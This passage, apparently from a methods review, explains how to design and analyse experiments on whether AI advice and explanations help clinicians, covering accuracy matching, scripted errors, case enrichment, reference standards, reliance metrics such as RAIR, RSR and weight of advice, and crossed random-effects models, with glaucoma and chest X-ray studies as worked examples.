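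The features in an explanation can also seem implausible to clinicians. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), explanations did not significantly increase doctors' adherence to the AI beyond the effect of the suggestion alone. Several doctors commented that the listed variables did not seem physiologically plausible. The null result could mean that explanations don't influence prescribing, or that these explanations were unconvincing.

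Researchers can vary the quality of an explanation while keeping the advice fixed. If a nonsensical explanation influences clinicians as much as a real one, its content can't be what persuades them. In part of the insulin study, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, the researchers shuffled the features and their contributions to produce faulty explanations for ten cases. Experts checked that none of the shuffled versions described a rare but plausible patient. The clinicians went through the same three steps as in the main experiment, without knowing that the explanation in the last step was faulty.

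A less drastic precaution would be to first have a few clinicians outside the experiment rate how plausible each explanation is. The researchers could then assign cases so that the conditions are balanced on plausibility as well as on urgency and the correctness of the AI's advice.

### One model or statistical adjustment

The simplest way to equalise accuracy is to show the same model's advice in every condition and change only the display. Researchers can then use any cases, including a representative sample with the model's natural errors. Two of the AI conditions in the glaucoma experiment did this, since the advice without an explanation and the advice with a feature list both came from the neural network. The experiment needed matching only because it also included the points score.

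This approach cannot compare a black box with a rule-based score, because the score is a separate model. It could have compared the score alone, the score with its points table, and the score shown as a SHAP chart. That experiment would show more about how displays affect clinicians, but not whether clinicians respond differently to a neural network.

If the AI's accuracy differed between conditions, researchers can still adjust for it statistically. Spitzer and colleagues did this by adding a term to the analysis for whether the advice was right. In its basic form, this adjustment assumes that correct advice improves decisions by the same amount in every condition. But an explanation may change that amount, for instance by making clinicians more willing to accept good advice and less willing to accept bad advice. To allow for this, researchers can estimate clinicians' accuracy separately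 for right and wrong advice in each condition, then combine the two estimates using the same weights in every condition. Reliable estimates require a reasonable number of wrong recommendations in every condition, and one per clinician is very few.

### Scripted advice

Researchers can also write the advice themselves and decide in advance when it will be right. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) used this method with 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Everyone judged the same eight chest X-rays, each with written findings and a suggested diagnosis. A senior radiologist had prepared this advice, and six other radiologists had tested the material for correctness.

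For four of the X-rays, chosen at random for each physician, the researchers added arrows pointing to the area the diagnosis was based on. They told about half of the physicians that the advice came from an AI system and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist called Dr. S. Johnson. The physicians could accept the diagnosis, accept it with a slight modification, or reject it and enter their own.

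The advice was worded identically throughout, so differences in its accuracy could not explain the results. Arrows raised the accuracy of internal and emergency physicians by 5.7 percentage points (*p* = 0.042). The radiologists gained 3.4 points, which was not significant (*p* = 0.12). They had less room to improve, since they were already right 88% of the time when they saw no arrows and believed the advice came from a colleague. On the hardest X-ray, the arrows seemed to help the radiologists considerably more.

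However, all the advice was correct, so accuracy measured only agreement with it, and a physician who accepted every diagnosis without looking at an X-ray would have scored 100%. The experiment shows that arrows make physicians with less training in radiology more likely to accept a correct diagnosis. It cannot show whether arrows help physicians recognise a wrong diagnosis or make them more likely to accept one.

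The missing half matters for any real system. Let *a* be the accuracy of the AI, *g* the gain in the physicians' accuracy when the advice is right, and *l* the loss when it is wrong. The net effect of the explanation is

*a* × *g* − (1 − *a*) × *l*.

If the AI is right 80% of the time and its correct advice produces the 5.7-point gain, an equal loss on wrong advice would leave a net gain of 3.4 points. A loss of 15 points would leave a net gain of 1.5, and a loss of about 23 would cancel the benefit. An experiment in which the AI is always right cannot estimate the loss from wrong advice.

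Gaube and colleagues say they wanted to test an ideal scenario. They also worried that, with only eight cases, a few mistakes would make the adviser look incompetent and lead physicians to dismiss good advice. An earlier experiment with the same X-rays, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), gives some support to this worry. Its 265 physicians each received six correct and two wrong diagnoses. They rated correct advice from the supposed AI at 4.96 out of 7, compared with 5.28 in the later, error-free experiment. Ratings of correct advice from the supposed human adviser hardly differed (5.28 and 5.26). The two groups took part two years apart, so the errors may not be the only reason for the difference, but the pattern suggests that an AI's mistakes can lower physicians' ratings of its correct advice.

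The physicians also had trouble rejecting the wrong diagnoses. In the 2021 experiment, 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the internal and emergency physicians gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong. That experiment had no arrows, so neither of the two experiments tested wrong advice with an explanation. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), which also used only correct advice, lists this as a limitation and recommends that later studies include errors.

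Normal images are also hard to include in an analysis of visual explanations. Gaube and colleagues had to leave two of their eight X-rays out of the 2023 analysis. One was normal, so it had no area to mark with an arrow, and a technical fault removed the arrows from the other. The results therefore come from six abnormal X-rays.

#### Assigning the errors

Scripting the advice lets researchers separate the effect of wrong advice from the difficulty of the case, which matched cases from real models do not allow. In the 2021 experiment, the two X-rays with wrong advice were chosen at random for each physician, so the same image came with correct advice for some physicians and wrong advice for others. In the glaucoma experiment, the wrong advice was always about the same four patients.

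Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, asked 56 clinically trained participants to look for fluid around the lungs in 24 chest X-rays. The researchers scripted the AI's advice, but it was wrong for the same six X-rays for everyone, so they had to adjust for difficulty in the analysis. They made the advice correct 75% of the time because an AI that was wrong half the time might have led participants to distrust it from the start, while one that was rarely wrong would have given them few errors to catch. They put two errors in each block of eight cases to make the pattern hard to guess.

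In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) showed 220 clinicians simulated antidepressant recommendations. Each clinician judged 12 scenarios with advice, covering four displays: no explanation, a list of influential features, a set of prescribing rules, and a placebo. The placebo stated only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes, so the researchers could separate the effect of seeing an explanation from the effect of its content. Two-thirds of the recommendations were correct. The researchers told participants that each recommendation came from a different model, to discourage them from forming an opinion of the AI's general accuracy. This keeps the scenarios more independent, but clinicians would normally form such an opinion by using one system every day.

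The weakness of all scripted designs is that the researcher invents the errors. A real model may fail on poor scans or unusual patients, and its explanation may contain clues to the failure that an invented explanation lacks.

### Case mixes and error rates unlike those in practice

Matching makes the conditions comparable with one another, but it does not make them resemble a clinic. The glaucoma cases came close to the models' performance in the test set for two of the three recommendations and were far from it for the third:

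| Recommendation | Correct among the 20 study cases | Correct in test set, neural network | Correct in test set, points score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer within 3 months | 4 of 7 (57%) | 52% | 56% |
| Refer within 3–12 months | 4 of 4 (100%) | 17% | 12% |
| No referral for now | 8 of 9 (89%) | 89% | 93% |

Advice to refer within three to twelve months was wrong more than four times out of five in the test set, but never in the experiment. An optometrist who learned during the session to rely on this recommendation would be badly misled in practice, and the experiment cannot show whether an explanation would have prevented this.

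The AI's error rate in other experiments also depends on which cases are chosen. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (2021) had 22 physicians read 16 case descriptions, and the AI's list of ten possible diagnoses included the correct one for only eight of them. Clinicians who notice that an AI is wrong half the time may start to ignore it, which makes it hard to predict how they would respond to a more accurate one.

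Researchers call a case set *enriched* when disease is more common in it than in ordinary practice, and the degree of enrichment varies widely. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (2025), a systematic review, lists one test set in which 118 of 169 chest X-rays showed nodules and another in which 75 of 421 showed lung cancer.

Enrichment changes the mix of errors an AI makes, even if the model stays the same. In the earlier study by Wang and colleagues, 404 of the 1,477 eyes in the three-month data (27%) had surgery. Their network correctly identified 84% of the eyes that had surgery and 82% of those that did not. Among 1,000 eyes with this surgery rate, it would produce about 131 false alarms and 43 misses, or three false alarms for every miss, the same ratio as in the optometrist experiment. If only 5% of eyes needed surgery, it would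 produce about 171 false alarms and eight misses, or 21 false alarms for every miss. The share of urgent recommendations that were correct would fall from 63% to 20%.

The records came from a specialist glaucoma centre. Optometrists presumably see fewer patients who need surgery soon, so they would need an explanation mainly to help them recognise false alarms.

Enrichment may also make clinicians more vigilant. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) warns that this could have increased how often readers corrected one another's errors. The researchers therefore advise against treating their correction rates as estimates for real screening, but argue that comparisons between conditions remain valid because every condition had the same enriched mix. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, designed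 a more direct check. They gave radiologists equal numbers of mammograms from women with and without cancer, all of which other radiologists had already assessed during routine screening, so the two sets of assessments can be compared.

Including a larger share of sick patients than a clinic would see can reverse a comparison of overall accuracy, although comparisons on some other measures still hold. Suppose an explanation helps clinicians identify 10 percentage points more of the sick patients but makes them wrongly flag 4 points more of the healthy ones. If half of the patients are sick, as in the experiment, accuracy rises by 5 − 2 = 3 points. If 5% are sick, as in the clinic, it falls by 3.8 − 0.5 = 3.3 points, even though the explanation has the same effect on each kind of patient. Researchers should therefore report results for sick and healthy patients separately and reweight them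 to a realistic mix, as the breast-screening researchers did.

### When the correct answer is a past decision

Matching cases on AI accuracy is only as reliable as the reference standard used to judge the AI's predictions. In the glaucoma experiment, that standard was the timing of surgery, which depends on the surgeon and the patient as well as the disease. Wang and colleagues counted only the four procedures that surgeons at their centre used most often for uncontrolled glaucoma. A surgeon elsewhere might treat the same disease with a different operation, which would not count as surgery in the data.

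How the wrongly predicted patients were chosen makes this problem worse. The three false alarms were patients whom two different models both placed in the most urgent category but who had no surgery within a year. Some may have had severe glaucoma and either declined an operation or been too frail for one. An urgent referral would have been sensible for those patients, even though the analysis counted optometrists who agreed with the AI as following wrong advice. Mislabelling a single patient could matter, because each optometrist saw only one supposedly wrong recommendation per condition.

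Timing creates another mismatch. The standard places a patient who has surgery in the fifth month in the category of referral within three to twelve months. But that patient must have seen a specialist before the surgery, quite possibly within the first three months. An optometrist who recommended an appointment that early would be marked as overestimating the urgency.

Jacobs and colleagues asked five psychopharmacologists to rate 24 antidepressants as a poor, fair or best choice for each fictional patient. Without advice, the participants, nearly 90% of whom were psychiatrists, averaged only 0.36 out of 1. Several drugs can be reasonable for the same patient, so a low score may reflect a difference of opinion as much as a mistake.

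The choice of reference standard can decide whether AI appears to help. Baltay and colleagues found a gain of 4.9 percentage points among Hungarian students (*p* = 0.002) when they used a public repository's labels as the standard. They also had one radiologist and two radiology residents grade the knee X-rays independently. This panel judged 23 of the 50 images indeterminate. On the other 27, the gain was 2.4 points and no longer significant (*p* = 0.178). Fewer images make any effect harder to detect, but the gain was also not significant when the researchers put all the indeterminate images back and counted them either as healthy or as diseased.

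One possible reason is that the AI had learned from labels in the same repository. If those labels miss mild disease, the model learns to miss it too, and a student who accepts its mistake is marked correct. The panel found disease in five images that the repository had labelled healthy, and changed no labels from diseased to healthy. However, its members often disagreed before they discussed the images (their kappa for healthy versus diseased was 0.38, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and they may have graded more severely than the original readers.

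The glaucoma models were also trained on surgery records from the same centre as the test patients. A panel of glaucoma specialists could review at least the four patients whose outcomes the AI predicted wrongly, without seeing its advice or the surgical outcomes, and judge how soon each should have been referred. If the panel considered one of the false alarms urgent, the researchers could replace that patient before the experiment began.

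## Measuring accuracy, reliance and opinion

The simplest measures use only the clinician's final decision, the AI advice and the reference standard, meaning the correct answer for each case.

| Measure | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct decisions ÷ all decisions | Which kind of mistake the clinician made |
| Sensitivity | Sick patients identified ÷ all sick patients | False alarms |
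| Specificity | Healthy patients cleared ÷ all healthy patients | Missed disease |
| Over-call rate | Decisions that were too urgent ÷ patients for whom that was possible | Whether the decision was off by one category or two |
| Under-call rate | Decisions that were not urgent enough ÷ patients for whom that was possible | Whether the decision was off by one category or two |
| Agreement | Decisions equal to the advice ÷ all decisions with advice | Whether the advice was right and whether it changed anything |
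| Agreement with wrong advice | Decisions equal to wrong advice ÷ all decisions with wrong advice | Whether the clinician would have made the same mistake unaided |
| Deviation | Average number of categories between decision and advice | The direction of the difference and whether it helped |

### Kinds of mistake

If 20 of 100 patients need an urgent referral, a clinician who never refers anyone urgently has an accuracy of 80%. A clinician who urgently refers all 20, plus 20 others who don't need it, has the same accuracy. But the first clinician has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%, while the second has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 75%.

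Sensitivity and specificity require dividing the answers into two groups. With three referral options, a researcher could compare urgent referrals with everything else, or any referral with none, and the results would differ. Over-call and under-call rates avoid this choice. In the glaucoma experiment, optometrists could over-call 15 of the 20 patients and under-call nine. These counts overlap because four patients belonged in the middle category, where either mistake was possible. Each condition had an average of 3.75 patients who could be over-called and 2.25 who could be under-called. At the unaided rates of 49% and 27%, an optometrist made about 1.8 over-calls and 0.6 under-calls for every five patients. Three-quarters of unaided mistakes were therefore over-calls, which affects how to interpret how often optometrists agreed with the AI.

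Average deviation gives a little more information than the agreement rate. A decision two categories from the advice counts once as a disagreement but twice in the deviation, so subtracting the disagreement rate from the average deviation gives the share of such decisions. That share is 5% for bare advice (0.33 − 0.28), 2% for the feature list and 1% for the score. Optometrists rarely moved that far from the advice, although only a move of two categories could correct the AI's errors in this experiment.

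### Agreement with right and wrong advice

Gomez and colleagues report agreement with all advice and with wrong advice, but not with right advice. The missing figure follows from the other two. Four of the five recommendations in each AI condition were right, so

agreement with right advice = (5 × overall agreement − agreement with wrong advice) / 4.

For bare advice, this is (5 × 0.72 − 0.77)/4, or about 0.71.

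| | No explanation | Feature attribution | Rule-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Agreement with right advice | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Agreement with wrong advice | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

Rounding in the published figures could shift the middle row by less than one percentage point. The optometrists' answers matched wrong advice more often than right advice in every condition.

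This pattern could arise even if the optometrists had ignored the AI completely, so it doesn't show that the AI was most persuasive when it was mistaken. Three of the four wrong recommendations were false alarms that both models raised, so these patients' test results probably looked bad to a human reader too. Optometrists also leaned towards urgency when they worked alone, and the correct recommendations matched that tendency less well, since only four of the 16 were urgent and eight were against referral.

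To measure over-reliance, researchers need to know how often clinicians would give the AI's wrong answer without seeing its advice. Suppose 75% of optometrists would have given that answer for these patients unaided. Bare advice would then have raised the rate by 2 percentage points, advice with a score by 10 and advice with a feature list by 17. If the unaided rate were 60%, the increases would be 17, 25 and 32 points. The optometrists made 87 unaided decisions about these patients, which would supply the baseline, but Gomez and colleagues did not report them separately.

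Comparisons between the AI conditions are less affected by the missing baseline. The same four patients rotated through the conditions at random, so the unaided rate should be about equal in each. The 15-point gap between the feature list and bare advice is therefore some evidence that the list made optometrists more likely to accept incorrect advice, though the number of cases is small.

The reanalysis also suggests that the score's small advantage in accuracy came from making optometrists follow the AI more often in general, without making them better at telling when it was wrong. Compared with bare advice, the score raised agreement by about 7 points when the advice was right and 8 points when it was wrong. The extra agreement with right advice added about 5.4 points to overall accuracy, but optometrists lost about 1.4 points because they no longer corrected the few errors they had caught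 with bare advice. The net gain is the 4 points in the published averages, which was not statistically significant.

### Useful and harmful switches

To tell whether AI advice changed a clinician's mind, researchers need that clinician's answer to the same case before they see the advice, because a baseline from other clinicians gives only an average. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI when they should, and 20 of them collected this first answer. Twenty of the 22 used lay participants or crowd workers, so researchers have developed these measures mostly without clinicians.

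The informative cases are those where the first answer and the advice differ. If one of the two is right, there are four possible outcomes, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names as follows:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
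| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Two fractions summarise how clinicians respond to AI advice. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is the share of wrong first answers that the clinician corrects after seeing right advice. *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is the share of right first answers that the clinician keeps after seeing wrong advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports both, along with the *switch fraction*, the share of all initial disagreements in which the person adopts the advice.

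Studies define over-reliance differently. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 experiments used an older definition, under which anyone who finally agrees with wrong advice has over-relied on it, even if they had given the same wrong answer beforehand. The optometrist experiment also used this definition. Under a third scheme, a clinician who corrects a mistake thanks to the AI shows "beneficial over-reliance". Rates from two studies may therefore not be comparable if the studies used different formulas.

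To illustrate the measures, suppose clinicians make 100 decisions, each with two options, and the AI is right in 80. The clinicians' first answers are right in 60 cases, and the AI is also right in 50 of those. The AI's advice could therefore correct the clinicians' mistakes in 30 cases and lead them to abandon right answers in 10. In the remaining 10, both are wrong.

| | Bare advice | Advice with an explanation |
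|---|---|---|
| Mistakes corrected, out of 30 | 18 | 24 |
| Right answers spoiled, out of 10 | 4 | 6 |
| RAIR | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| RSR | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Switch fraction | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Final accuracy | 74% | 78% |
| Agreement with wrong advice | 70% | 80% |

The explanation improves accuracy by making clinicians switch to the AI's recommendation more often, whether it is right or wrong. The rate of agreement with wrong advice overstates the harm the advice causes. When clinicians receive advice without an explanation, they agree with 14 of the 20 wrong recommendations, but they had already made ten of those mistakes before seeing the advice.

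Real experiments have found similar trade-offs. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced a higher RAIR than feature-based explanations, but a lower RSR than advice with no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that natural-language explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, so the gain is not evidence that they helped people distinguish right advice from wrong.

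Researchers should also report how many decisions switched from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right, rather than only the net change. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, asked 94 student and qualified radiographers to judge X-rays of the arm and hand before and after seeing an AI's heatmap and diagnosis. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Because these figures are differences in group accuracy, a fall of about 5 points could mean 5 harmful switches per 100 decisions and no useful ones, or 15 harmful and 10 useful.

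Asking for a first answer risks anchoring and also lengthens the session. The fractions can also be based on very few decisions. If 20% of the optometrists would have correctly judged a patient for whom the AI's prediction was wrong, the RSR for each condition would depend on only about 17 people.

### Too much reliance or poor selection

RAIR and RSR score each decision by its outcome. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that a clinician can't know in advance whether the advice is right. Following advice that has a 90% chance of being correct is a good decision even when the advice turns out to be wrong. They instead compare people with an ideal decision maker who sees the same information and uses the probabilities to choose between the person's first answer and the advice.

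In the invented example, the first answer and the advice differ in 40 cases. Suppose 30 of these cases have clear scans, on which the AI is right 27 times, and ten have blurred scans, on which it is right three times. The best policy is to follow the AI on clear scans and keep the first answer on blurred ones, which gives 34 right answers out of 40. Adding the 50 cases where both were right from the start brings the best possible accuracy to 84%.

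With bare advice, clinicians reached 74%, 10 points below the best. They followed the AI in 22 of the 40 disagreements, when the ideal number was 30. Someone who followed it only 22 times but always picked clear scans would have reached 77.6%. Guo and colleagues call the first part of the shortfall (84 − 77.6 = 6.4 points) *reliance loss* and the rest (3.6 points) *discrimination loss*. With the explanation, clinicians followed the AI in exactly 30 disagreements, so the reliance loss disappeared. But they often chose the wrong ones, and the discrimination loss grew to 6 points. (In the published method, each loss is divided by the improvement that the ideal decision maker could achieve over the better of the human and the AI alone, here 84 − 80 = 4 points.)

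This separation helps explain the glaucoma results. The optometrists accepted most of the AI's errors, so they seemed to over-rely on it, yet they would have been far more accurate if they had followed it every time. Both can be true when people follow an AI too seldom and overrule it in the wrong cases. Researchers can't calculate how much each problem contributed without first answers. Even with those answers, they would need enough cases to estimate how often the AI and the clinicians are right on each kind of patient.

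### When the answer is a number

For doses, ages and probabilities, clinicians can move part of the way towards the advice. *Weight of advice* measures how far:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

The weight of advice is 0 if the clinician keeps their initial estimate, 0.5 if they move halfway to the advice and 1 if they adopt it. A negative value means they moved away from the advice, and a value above 1 means they moved past it. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down, which would turn 0.5 into 2.) *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), an experiment on ordering blood before surgery, used this measure to assess how far clinicians accepted the advice.

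Weight of advice is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and erratic when the two are close. An average of 0.5 could mean that every clinician moved halfway toward the advice, or that half adopted it and half ignored it. Most importantly, the measure doesn't depend on the correct answer, so it can't show whether clinicians were right to change their estimates.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, proposed a measure of whether clinicians rely on a model appropriately. Ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation as well. For each image, the measure compares whether the model was closer to the truth than the clinician's first estimate with whether the clinician then moved closer to the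 model.

- Moving towards a better model, or not moving towards one that is no better, is *appropriate reliance*.
- Not moving towards a better model is *under-reliance*.
- Moving towards a model that is no better is *over-reliance*.

This avoids having to decide how close an estimate must be to count as correct. However, it doesn't depend on how far the clinician moved or whether the final estimate improved, as these invented cases show:

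| True age | First estimate | Model | Final estimate | Weight of advice | Classification | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 weeks | 30 | 33 | 31 | 0.33 | Over-reliance | Fell from 1 week to 0 |
| 30 weeks | 26 | 31 | 35 | 1.8 | Appropriate | Rose from 4 weeks to 5 |

In the first case, the model's answer was less accurate than the clinician's but erred in the opposite direction, so the clinician reached exactly the right answer by moving a little towards it. Researchers should therefore also report the change in error.

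Clinicians in this study gave their first estimates at least 24 hours before their second. The delay makes them less likely to stick to their first answer, but it allows random variation to look like reliance. Suppose a clinician guesses 26 weeks for a 30-week fetus, and on another day ignores the model's estimate of 30 and guesses 29. The weight of advice is 0.75, even though the advice had no influence. Extreme first guesses tend to be followed by less extreme ones, which are usually closer to an accurate model's estimate. A control group that answers twice without advice would show how large this effect is.

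### Time and confidence

Time per case runs from when the case appears to when the clinician answers. Researchers usually report the median, because a single interruption can distort an average. Times are comparable only if they cover the same work in every condition. Nicolson and colleagues could not compare unaided times with the others because clinicians also had to mark useful regions of the image in the unaided stage. In the glaucoma experiment by Gomez and colleagues, the recorded time included filling in an "objective matrix". If this matrix is the set of ratings after each patient, the AI conditions included two extra questions, and advice without an explanation may have saved more than the reported 7 seconds. Saving time is not necessarily good, since clinicians can work faster by checking less.

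Confidence ratings are most useful alongside accuracy, because an explanation could usefully make clinicians surer when they are right and less sure when they are wrong without changing their average confidence. One simple measure is a clinician's average confidence in correct decisions minus their average confidence in wrong ones. *Knowing About Knowing* instead takes the number of answers participants think they got right and subtracts the number they actually got right, so a positive result means overconfidence.

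### Why trust and preference can't replace performance

Nicolson and colleagues distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who rated an AI as more trustworthy followed its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Following advice improves decisions only if the advice is right often enough.

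The effect of explanations on clinicians' trust is uncertain. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) screened 778 publications and found ten that measured this effect in practising clinicians. Five reported that explanations increased trust, three found no clear effect, and two found that the effect varied with the type of explanation. All ten had a moderate or higher risk of bias.

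The ten studies also measured different things and called them trust. Some used rating scales with five, six, seven or ten points, and others used interviews. One used radiologists' confidence as a proxy for trust, and another asked 295 physicians about their intention to use AI. The smallest study had two physicians. It is therefore hard to predict from five positive results out of ten how much an explanation would change trust in a given clinic.

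More trust is not necessarily better. In one of the ten studies, 41 medical practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify wrong recommendations. In another, the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, arrows made internal and emergency physicians more accurate without noticeably changing their trust. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that none of the ten studies tried to establish what level of trust would be appropriate.

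Trust can fall while performance improves. The radiographers' overall accuracy rose from 52.2% before any AI feedback to 60.6% after they saw the AI's diagnosis, but their average trust, on a scale from 0 to 5, fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified staff. Sixteen of the 94 gave no final rating, which may have affected the averages. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, so the drop in trust may have been reasonable. Strong and colleagues found that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence in 11 of 57 studies. In three of those 11, some clinicians still over-relied on the AI or showed a related bias.

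Preference has similar limits, as the optometrists' liking for the score shows. Opinions can still be related to performance. In the sonographer study, the clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to be those whose estimates improved. Opinions also help predict whether clinicians will use a system at all, so they are worth collecting as a separate outcome.

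## Analysing decisions that share clinicians and cases

The 87 optometrists in the glaucoma experiment each assessed 20 patients, making 1,740 decisions in total. These carry much less information than 1,740 decisions by different people about different patients would, because decisions that share a clinician or a case are correlated. A skilled optometrist tends to do better than colleagues on all 20 patients, and most optometrists get a difficult patient wrong.

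Let ρ_clinician be the correlation between two decisions by the same clinician, and ρ_case the correlation between two clinicians' decisions on the same case. Each decision shares its clinician with 19 others and its case with 86 others, so the variance of overall accuracy is larger than it would be for independent decisions by a factor of

1 + 19ρ_clinician + 86ρ_case.

If the correlations are 0.05 and 0.2, the factor is about 19, and the 1,740 decisions give an estimate of overall accuracy about as precise as 91 independent decisions would. Comparisons between conditions lose less precision, because a balanced design uses the same clinicians and cases in every condition.

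Gomez and colleagues seem to have calculated two confidence intervals as if 435 decisions came from 435 participants. The first is for accuracy with bare advice, in their results table, and the second is for the optometrists' average distance from that advice (0.28 to 0.39). If two decisions by the same optometrist had a correlation of 0.2, the second interval should be about a third wider. They seem to have avoided the mistake in the significance test for distance, because its 172 degrees of freedom equal (3 − 1) × (87 − 1), the number for one value per optometrist in each of three conditions.

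### Tests on each clinician's average

The usual way to handle decisions that share a clinician is to average each clinician's decisions in each condition and compare the averages. Gomez and colleagues chose among several such tests based on the type of data.

*Repeated-measures analysis of variance* (ANOVA) divides the variation in the averages into differences between clinicians, differences between conditions and a remainder. It compares the differences between conditions with the remainder, so a clinician's general skill does not count as noise. The test assumes that the remainder is roughly normally distributed and that the difference between two conditions varies across clinicians by the same amount for every pair of conditions. With two conditions, it is equivalent to a paired *t*-test.

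The researchers used Friedman's test when the data failed a check for normality. The test uses only ranks, so it does not need normally distributed data, but it ignores the size of the differences. If the ranks are the same, a clinician who improves from 0.4 to 0.6 counts the same as one who improves from 0.2 to 1.0.

The glaucoma researchers used the *aligned rank transform* for ratings and response times. In an experiment with several factors, this method subtracts the estimated effects of every factor except the one under test, ranks what is left, and runs an ordinary ANOVA on the ranks. The glaucoma experiment had only one factor, the type of support, so the method amounts to ranking all the responses together. *An Aligned Rank Transform Procedure for Multifactor Contrast Tests* (2021) used simulated data with no real differences to test a version of the method that compares particular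 conditions. The false positive rate generally stayed close to the intended 5%, but it averaged 37% in some designs with data from a Cauchy distribution, which has so many extreme values that it has no mean. *t*-tests on the same designs gave 2.5%. Response times also have long tails, for example when someone answers the phone in the middle of a case, but they are rarely that extreme.

After a significant overall result, researchers compare the conditions in pairs, with paired *t*-tests or with Wilcoxon tests, which use ranks. Four conditions make six pairs. The Holm correction puts the six *p*-values in order and requires the smallest to be below 0.05/6, or about 0.008, the next below 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first failure. This limits the chance of even one false positive among the six comparisons to 5%. The correction assumes that each *p*-value is valid, so it cannot correct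 an analysis that leaves out a source of variation.

#### Only six possible scores

A clinician's average accuracy over five cases can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. If a clinician has a 60% chance of being right on each case, their averages in two conditions will be equal about a quarter of the time. The standard Wilcoxon test drops these ties, so it would leave out about a quarter of the clinicians. Agreement with wrong advice is an even coarser measure, because with only one wrong recommendation per condition it can only be 0 or 1.

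The published averages also suggest that case difficulty mattered a great deal in this experiment, though none of the tests includes it. If every unaided decision had the same 51% chance of being right, the optometrists' averages would have a standard deviation of √(0.51 × 0.49/5), or 0.22, and differences in skill would make it larger. The reported figure is only 0.16, and it is about as low with the feature list and the score. This is probably because some kinds of patient were much easier to judge than others, and each optometrist received the same mix in every condition. For example, if one patient in five were always judged correctly, one never, and the other three half the time, the standard deviation would be 0.17.

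### A model of individual decisions

The alternative is to analyse the decisions themselves and give both clinicians and cases a place in the model. Statisticians call the two *crossed* when each clinician judges many cases and many clinicians judge each case. Let *p* be the probability that clinician *i* is right about case *j* in condition *k*, when that condition comes in position *t*. A logistic model with crossed random effects is

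ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = β₀ + β_k + γ_t + u_i + w_j + a_ik + b_jk

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β₀ | Log odds of a correct decision for an average clinician and case, unaided and in the first block |
| β_k | Average effect of condition *k* compared with working unaided |
| γ_t | Effect of position, such as practice or fatigue |
| u_i | General skill of clinician *i* |
| w_j | Easiness of case *j* |
| a_ik | How much more or less than average condition *k* helps clinician *i* |
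| b_jk | How much more or less than average condition *k* helps with case *j* |

Modelling the logarithm of the odds keeps the predicted probability between 0 and 1. A β_k of 0.4 multiplies the odds by about 1.5, which would raise an accuracy of 50% to 60%.

The β and γ terms are *fixed effects*, which the software estimates one by one. The other four are *random effects*. The model treats them as draws from normal distributions with a mean of zero, and the software estimates how widely each one varies. This allows conclusions about clinicians and cases outside the experiment. According to *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019), it is enough that the researcher could have chosen other cases, even if the sample isn't strictly random. In the glaucoma experiment, those would be other patients on whom the two models agree.

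The term b_jk, which lets a display's effect vary from patient to patient, is the easiest to overlook. For example, a feature list that names a thin nerve fibre layer might help when the scan is clear and mislead when it is poor. An experiment with 20 patients has only those 20 from which to estimate this variation.

In the glaucoma study, the unaided condition always came first, so no analysis can separate its effect from the effect of coming first without further assumptions. The researchers also fixed the share of wrong advice at one in five, so the model should include whether the advice was right as a fixed effect and let that effect differ between conditions. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar term in its analysis of an experiment in which 693 people judged whether a human or an AI had written a text. A pilot had suggested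 that some explanations steered people towards answering "human", so the researchers let the effect of each explanation method differ between human and AI texts.

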